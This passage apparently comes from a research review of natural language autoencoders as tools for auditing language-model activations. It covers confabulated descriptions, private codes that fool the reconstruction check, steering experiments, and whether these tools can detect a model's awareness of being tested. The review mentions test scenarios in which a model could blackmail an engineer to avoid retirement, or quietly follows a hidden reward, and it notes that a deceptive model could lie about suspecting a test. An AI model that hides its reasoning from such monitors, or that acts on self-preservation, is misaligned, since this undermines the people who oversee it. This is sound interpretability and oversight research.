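In an earlier experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. The descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA attributed the event to groups at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout more accurately described an academic event, in a "likely university setting", that involved Korean language or culture, but this description was less specific than the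 text.

A simple calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs 1 point, and leaving a claim out costs nothing. A claim that is true with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, a theme would earn 2 × 0.64 − 1, or 0.28 points, on average, and a detail would earn 2 × 0.24 − 1, or −0.52. The verbalizer can raise its reward by getting more details right, but leaving details out is easier if the activation contains few readable ones.

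The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes a reward that takes less compute and needs no judge. A program extracts the names and numbers from each description and calculates the share that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42.

A matching name can still be part of a false claim. If Alice lent Bob a book in the source text, "Bob lent Alice a book" would still receive full marks. The NLA could also raise its score by mentioning only the one or two names it predicts with the most confidence. Because the reward favours words from the source, it also encourages text inversion.

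### Scoring vagueness and confabulation together

A decoder that always answered "The model is processing text" would never make a false claim, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. Suppose one description makes ten specific claims, four of them right, and another makes two general claims, both right. The first has an assertion risk of 60% and the second has a risk of zero, but an auditor may learn more from the first if there is some way to tell its four correct claims from the six false ones.

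Scoring only for specific answers rewards a decoder for guessing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the same oracles that gave vague answers also gave confident but made-up ones when the researchers pushed for specifics.

A lower error rate is an improvement only if the decoder still makes as many correct, specific claims. The classification questions that Lek and colleagues used are a weak check on this, since general themes are enough to answer most of them. Their hard-negative test is better because a description that gives only the topic gets no credit.

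Bauer and colleagues score confabulation and vagueness separately in AObench, with a higher confabulation score being better. When they replaced the LatentQA training questions with their own, the oracle's answers became more specific, but its confabulation score got worse at first, which they attribute to the answers containing more claims that could be wrong. Further changes to the training raised the confabulation score from 68.8% to 84.6%. Across all the changes, the chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The oracle therefore didn't reduce its errors just by becoming vaguer, although 0.205 is still low.

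## If the activation can be rebuilt from the text, is the text true?

The public NLAs rebuild activations well, but at least three-quarters of the claims that a judge could check in their descriptions lacked support in the source text. A high FVE therefore doesn't mean most of the claims are true. Reconstruction could still be a useful check if true claims contributed more to it than false ones. Users could then keep the claims that matter for reconstruction and ignore the rest.

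### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction needs no labels, so researchers can use it to check any description automatically. Descriptions have also become more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested how much a judge could learn from the descriptions at several points in training. Scores on their five evaluations improved as FVE rose. Some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on questions that classify the input text.

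The researchers also deleted one claim at a time from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

effect of claim c = ‖h − R(z without c)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy in individual descriptions, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". An auditor with a single description couldn't use the reconstructor to tell which of several names the verbalizer had invented.

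### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. They imagine a description that lists words the activation responds to, like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list to rebuild the vector, in which case deleting the explanation might not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

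Their second example comes from an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found signs that the model represented Texas as a step towards answering "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how Texas entered the calculation. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, both would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld concede that this is an idealised case, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases wouldn't give identical reconstructions.

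They also offer another interpretation of the deletion experiment: the score may depend on how close a claim's wording brings the reconstructor to the right vector. True claims would then do best because they are usually the closest. As evidence, they point out that false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. If reconstruction measured truth, they argue, both kinds should help equally little. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

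This argument shows that a text can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt from it, but not how often this happens. If true wording nearly always gave the closest vector, reconstruction would still be a good practical check.

### Reversing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim removes its topic along with its content. If a description wrongly states that Bob lent Alice a book, deleting the sentence also removes the mentions of Bob, Alice, the book and the loan, which may all help the reconstructor. Dingeto therefore replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest unchanged.

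Dingeto measures reconstruction with a score adjusted for chance:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and cos is the cosine similarity, calculated after centring the vectors. The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The effect of a claim is then

drop = r(z) − r(z with claim c reversed)

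A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims by the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, but few of the claims mattered to that score:

| Smallest drop that counts as grounded | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The edits have to be small for this to work. One language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The model used for the table made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

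The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. In a control, Dingeto added topics to descriptions and ranked them by reconstruction score. The ranking recovered only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, about 7.5% would be grounded, but a control on topics can't establish the miss rate for names and numbers. The test could also miss a detail that appears twice in a description, since the reconstructor can still use the second mention after the first is changed.

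Many of the details may also be missing from the activation, since Dingeto's probes could rarely recover specific facts from it. A verbalizer can't faithfully report a name that the activation doesn't contain, but inventing one barely lowers the score.

Dingeto tried two ways of training the verbalizer to make more grounded claims. Both raised the score they rewarded, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit didn't change. The verbalizer apparently learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised the score.

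### False words that help the reconstructor

A claim can also be grounded and false. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so the right description was always known. Each story names a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation taken after the first three details but before the last two.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description had a reconstruction score of 0.94, although four of its five details were wrong:

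| Detail | True word | NLA's word | Drop when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.05, three false words count as grounded and the only true one doesn't. This can happen because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. If the verbalizer always writes "market" for a forest, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the forest activation from "market". The activation doesn't contain the later activity, so "paint" can't be a code for it and must help the reconstructor in some other way.

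Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found these codes in all five NLAs trained in the standard way. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

An independent reconstructor can expose these codes. Dingeto trained one without any output from the verbalizer under test, so it could not have learned that "market" meant a forest. When it replaced the original reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new reconstructor being less accurate overall.

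*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that the original pair's score can't reveal a code of this kind. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ a consistent exchange of words, such as "forest" for "market" and "market" for "forest". If the verbalizer applies the exchange and the reconstructor reverses it, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as before, so its FVE is the same, but anyone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will be misled. No FVE is high enough to rule this out. The paper notes that, despite this proof, reconstruction and accuracy could still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces.

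### Do full-size NLAs use private codes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden coding by rewriting the descriptions from their Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information. The researchers found little evidence of hidden coding, though they think it would probably appear if training continued long enough.

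Dingeto ran similar tests on the public Qwen NLA:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor clearly uses the meaning of the text, because a code hidden in punctuation or exact word choice would not survive a paraphrase so well.

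But neither set of tests would detect the kind of code in Mia's story. A paraphrase or French translation of "Mia is at the market" still mentions a market, so the reconstructor could go on treating the market as a forest. Dingeto first trained those NLAs on correct descriptions, and the stories still contained such codes, so a warm start doesn't always prevent them.

An independent reconstructor is a better test for codes that use ordinary words in the wrong sense. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests two public NLAs, one for Gemma-3-12B and one for Qwen2.5-7B, by giving each one's descriptions to the other's reconstructor. The two models encode information differently, so the Gemma reconstructor can't rebuild a Qwen activation. Instead, it converts a description and several candidate accounts of the conversation into vectors, then ranks the accounts by how similar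 their vectors are to the description's.

Gemma's reconstructor ranked accounts from Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own did, so the test found no private code in Qwen's descriptions. For Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that Gemma's NLA has some private conventions.

Such conventions don't explain why it is so hard to tell true accounts from false ones that differ in a detail or two. Even with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, these rankings closed only about 18% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score for Qwen, and at most 28% for Gemma. When the researcher paraphrased the true account, the gain over guessing was no longer significant. The rankings are therefore a poor test of truth, because they depend on how a true statement is worded.

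### True statements that earn no reward

False claims can go unpunished, and true ones can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show this with a short calculation. When the activation h and the rebuilt vector u both have length one,

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u

The reconstructor produces one vector for each text, but several activations may fit the same text. If μ is the mean of those activations, the average loss is 2 − 2 μ·u. It is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ:

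minimum loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Even a perfect reconstructor can therefore reward a text only for its effect on the mean. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

| Description | Activations that fit | Length of the mean | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Right, left, up, down | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
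| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four possibilities, but it gets no reward because right and left cancel out. "Right or up" also rules out two possibilities, and it removes most of the loss. The two statements contain the same amount of information, and their rewards differ only because of where the remaining activations lie.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the possibilities that fit a description rarely cancel exactly. The example shows that true information can earn no reward, but not how much this affects an actual NLA. It also doesn't explain why a verbalizer would add false claims, because it covers only the reward for true ones.

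### Adding noise to the reconstruction task

Lek and colleagues designed a method called Flow-NLA to reward the information that ordinary reconstruction misses. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation x.
2. A program mixes the activation with random noise ε to get a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.
3. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation, the noise level and the description, and estimates the noise.
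4. The program adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels, and descriptions with a smaller total error earn more reward.

The reward is

reward = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the estimated noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, which is nearly all noise, to 8, which is nearly all activation.

Suppose the true activation points right, but noise has moved it about halfway towards up. The description "horizontal" helps because it rules out up and leaves right as the best guess. Averaged over all four directions, the description gains about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information from halving the number of possibilities.

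The researchers trained both kinds of NLA on three models. The table gives percentages, except for writing defects, where it gives the average number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages per description.

| Target model | Method | Assertion risk | Classification questions right | Continuations right | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7 | 79.7 | 97.6 | 1.63 |
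| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3 | 77.5 | 96.0 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered assertion risk by 8.5 to 17 points, and the judge could still answer about as many questions from the descriptions. Flow-NLA did slightly worse at separating similar texts for Qwen and Gemma. When the judge had to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did worse for Qwen and Apertus but better for Gemma.

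This is an improvement, but 61% to 73% of the claims still failed. The new reward doesn't check claims against the source text either, and Lek and colleagues say it may still reward unsupported wording. They caution that it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward because the runs differed in other ways, such as the reconstructors' warm starts.

### What happens as reconstruction improves

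If reconstruction favoured true claims, descriptions should become more accurate as training continues. None of the studies that tracked accuracy during ordinary NLA training found this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same while the writing got worse.

Lek and colleagues found that descriptions got worse as FVE rose. They combined assertion risk R and writing defects D at each point t in training into one index:

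index = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

where R(0) and D(0) are the values after the warm start. The index had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. These correlations aren't about false claims alone, because half of the index measures bad writing. Any two quantities that both rise during training will also be correlated, even if neither causes the other. The comparison with Flow-NLA is stronger evidence that the reward matters, because assertion risk stayed near or below its starting level under Flow-NLA.

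*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, by Zhang and Turner, reports a larger decline. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from two different warm starts. In one, Claude tried to describe the text accurately, and in the other it tried to make every statement false. A judge then rated how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text, which Zhang and Turner call "plausible":

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
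|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the NLA with more plausible claims less accurate and did little to correct the other.

Training did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 9% of outputs after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help tell activations apart, and it takes up limited space.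 But a false statement that varies with the activation can help with reconstruction, so the same pressure doesn't remove it.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons false descriptions reconstruct so well. A few true details may be enough, especially the last token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when it made up everything else. An NLA whose warm start contained only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, like the private codes in Mia's story. The experiments don't show how much each contributes, and they used one small model and only 20,000 documents.

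Differences in target models, judges and warm-start data may explain why the studies disagree about whether accuracy stays flat or falls. The models whose accuracy stayed flat were much more capable than those whose accuracy fell.

The text can also lose some kinds of useful information with further training. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs, covering four versions of the method, for 500 steps each. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts. But they got worse at showing in which historical period a passage was written, and at naming a technique the target model could have used to solve a maths problem without writing out its reasoning.

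Their explanation is that the verbalizer has limited space, so it replaces information that helps an auditor with information that improves reconstruction more. The maths technique may matter a lot to an auditor but account for little of the activation. If this explanation is right, developers who train an NLA until FVE stops rising may have a worse auditing tool than they had earlier in the run. They can avoid this by choosing the version that does best on auditing tasks with known answers.

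### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the decoder. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to one of the target model's layers during training. They have to recover chosen content from the activations, such as which of 64 common words appeared in the recent text. The target model trains on its usual objective and the predictors' errors together:

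total loss = next-token loss + w · predictor loss

The weight w determines how strongly training favours readable activations. The correct answers come from the text itself, so this objective does not reward the model for developing a code that only one reconstructor can decode.

RECAP solved the problem in the template stories. New NLAs trained on these models described the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

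The results were weaker on Pythia-160M. With RECAP, new probes could detect 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. RECAP raised the model's loss by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. This is equivalent to about a 1% increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, and perplexity by about 15% to 22%.

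The descriptions left out much of this readable content. A new NLA mentioned only 29% of the words it could have. Of the words it did state, 44% were in the text, up from 6% without RECAP. The reconstruction still depended on some false words.

The probes were more reliable than the NLA's text. Dingeto tested this by replacing a true word in a description with a false one. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, but the least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022. Someone trying to hide a lie from the reconstruction test could therefore avoid about 87% of the penalty by choosing the false word carefully. A probe on the RECAP model still separated these false words from true ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

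This protection covers only the content that developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one. The benefit also fades quickly if developers remove the predictors during later training, though applying the predictor loss at every tenth step preserved much of it.

In these experiments, the chosen content was always something in the input text, which an auditor could already read. To apply RECAP to the warfarin conversation, developers would need training examples labelled with whether the target model had recognised the danger, and the auditor doesn't have those labels. Making content readable also doesn't mean the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that contained the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

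## Can the text show what a model believes or why it acted?

An accurate description of an activation may still not explain what the model did, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. In the warfarin example, suppose the target model tells the user to phone a pharmacist, and the decoder writes, "The model has noticed a risk of bleeding." An auditor could draw three conclusions from this, and each needs its own evidence:

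| Conclusion | Meaning in this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about X | The activation differs between conversations with and without a bleeding risk | The decoder beats its null models, including hard negatives |
| The model represents X as true | The model treats bleeding as a real danger to the father | The reading follows the reasons to expect bleeding, even when every text mentions it, and the model's other answers fit |
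| X caused the behaviour | The model recommended a pharmacist because of this danger | Changing the representation changes the advice as predicted, and other changes of the same size don't |

Suppose the user adds, "My brother says these two cause bleeding, but he's wrong about everything." The activation will carry information about bleeding whether or not the model accepts the warning. The auditor could attribute the same warning to a pharmacist in one version and to the brother in another. If the decoder produces the same text for both, the text probably reflects the topic rather than what the model has concluded.

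A model's answers can also differ from what its activations contain. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and argues that later stages of training change how a model reads out what it represents. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the activations.

Evidence about causes has to come from intervention. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an intervention should change the targeted information without damaging the rest of the model's state. Otherwise, the behaviour may change only because the model has stopped working properly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore counts changes to the intended action separately from changes to any other action. In that study, a readout of an agent's activations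 predicted how strongly the agent favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used only length reached 0.64, so even a good prediction can depend heavily on a simple feature such as length.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

NLAs make one kind of intervention easy, because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it as follows:

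1. The verbalizer describes an activation h in a text z.
2. The researchers edit the text to get z′.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each text, and the difference between the two is Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
4. The researchers add this difference to the original activation and let the target model continue.

The new activation is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. Using the difference removes errors that both reconstructions share.

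In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

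The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

In the rhyme experiment, the added vector may just make the word "mouse" more likely, because the edited text contains that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to present even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions, and added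 the average at a single token of the system prompt. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions.

Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and the model still answered with a number every time. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so promoting words from the edited text wouldn't explain the switch to odd numbers. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

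### Does the edit work like a new instruction?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state at that token affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, because the edit could affect all three in the same way.

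The random vector rules out only the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect. To test whether the verbalizer's description mattered, researchers could write the sentences "Even numbers are rewarded" and "Even numbers are penalised" without looking at any activation, then steer the model with the difference between the two sentences' reconstructions. If that vector worked equally well, the experiment would be evidence that the reconstructor produces good steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer read the activation correctly.

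Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited descriptions on a larger scale and left the same question open. Vitenko studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that often stops to check its work on maths problems. At 35 points in one solution, each just before such a check, Vitenko replaced the NLA's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko then averaged the 35 resulting differences into a single vector and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On 1,319 school-level problems, the model wrote 45.8% less text and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points.

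Vitenko did not test whether hand-written sentences would have produced an equally good vector. The method worked even though the NLA performed poorly on the model's reasoning, where its FVE was 0.30, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. One published description quotes a sentence that the model never wrote. An edit can therefore steer a model even when other parts of the description are false.

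Šekrst and Geld still think edits could help check individual claims. An auditor could change the clause that states what an activation does, then rebuild the activation from both the original and the edited text. If the two rebuilt activations barely differ, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If they do differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the clause describes. This check would also need a comparison with hand-written text, for the same reason as the reward experiment.

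### Does an NLA show that a model suspects a test?

The most thorough attempt to measure something like a belief concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Developers care about this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

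Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match.

**Tests and ordinary use.** The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with ordinary use of Claude. The ordinary conversations included some that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, since these resemble alignment tests. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions indicated a test. They counted 4% of Claude Code transcripts as aware, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

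**Steering.** On six evaluations, the NLA mentioned a test more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards the model's representation of being tested, and less often when they pushed them away from it. The steering vector was the activations for a prompt that tells the model it is in a test, minus those for a matched control prompt. The researchers also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. Six had shown almost no test awareness to begin with. On the other three, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the NLA's mentions of a test and the model's own.

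Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The blackmail test was an exception, because the model wrote about its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA detected it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, so they can miss the passage where the model mentions a test. But the NLA also failed to mention this suspicion at tokens right next to such passages. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

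A score of 20% also doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. But the question could lead it to combine clues it hadn't combined earlier, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Suspicion or an artificial-looking prompt?

Šekrst and Geld object that something simpler than suspicion could explain all three results. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would also differ between tests and ordinary use and change when Claude makes a prompt more realistic.

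This objection applies to some of the descriptions counted as showing test awareness. They mention a "swebench task format" or a "GPQA-style question", both named after well-known benchmarks. A model can recognise the style of a question without concluding that someone is testing it, since students also paste exam questions into chatbots.

The steering result is harder to explain this way, because the vector came from an explicit statement about testing rather than from artificial-looking prompts. But adding the vector may only have put the concept of testing into the activations. The NLA would then have decoded it like any other injected concept, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

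Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a text's appearance can explain nearly all of a similar result with probes. Devbunova trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user messages of similar length, then tested it on user messages rewritten as benchmark questions and on evaluation items in conversational form. A second probe, trained on all four kinds of text, served as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of texts that each probe classified as evaluations.

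| Text | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational evaluation items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Casual user messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. The other probe no longer relied on format, but it may not have learned to recognise evaluations. All the user messages came from one collection of chats and the evaluation items came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to tell the sources apart by topic or wording.

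Comparing a trained probe with a random one doesn't show whether the trained probe responds to the purpose of a prompt or to its appearance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separate evaluations from ordinary use with an AUC above 0.7, and uses a random probe as a control. This control shows only that an arbitrary direction in the activations wouldn't do as well.

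To separate the two explanations for NLAs, researchers could vary a prompt's appearance independently of the model's reasons to suspect a test. One prompt could look like an exam question but contain convincing signs that it comes from a student who needs help with homework. Another could read like an ordinary message but contain clues that the situation is staged, such as a company database in which every customer has the same birthday. The NLA measure should be higher for the staged message if it tracks suspicion, and higher for the homework question if it tracks appearance. The clues shouldn't include words like "test", because the NLA could repeat them from the text.

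Even a clear result from this experiment wouldn't show that suspicion changed what the model did. To learn whether Opus declined to blackmail the engineer because it suspected a test, researchers would have to reduce its suspicion and see whether it declined less often.

### Predicting which edits change a model's behaviour

An explanation of why a model acted should help someone predict what it would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test three tools that read activations. They needed many behaviours with known causes, so they built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

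1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. For each behaviour, Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, runs the target model again, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the proposed explanation.

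In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and described the range of its output wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled Gemma, because the function doesn't treat "max" as an upper limit.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, which made the claim true, or by at most 15, which made it false. A predictor model then estimated the probability of each claim, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. These are the AUC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

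| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. For Opus, the researchers varied the number of tool uses and token positions, and used another model to optimise the prompts overnight, but none of this improved the predictions.

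To see why, they looked at the NLA's descriptions for a subset of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the targeted feature and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three claims, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions of every token in the transcript, not just those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

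Weaker hints were more common. The descriptions supported the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that mattered, but also for 30% of those that didn't. Adding these hints to Opus's prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

Opus used the NLA's descriptions, but when they didn't state a connection, it often took that as a sign that the edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one example, a user asked about the goals that video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Gemma's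 activations may have contained that association, but it wasn't why Gemma chose the channel.

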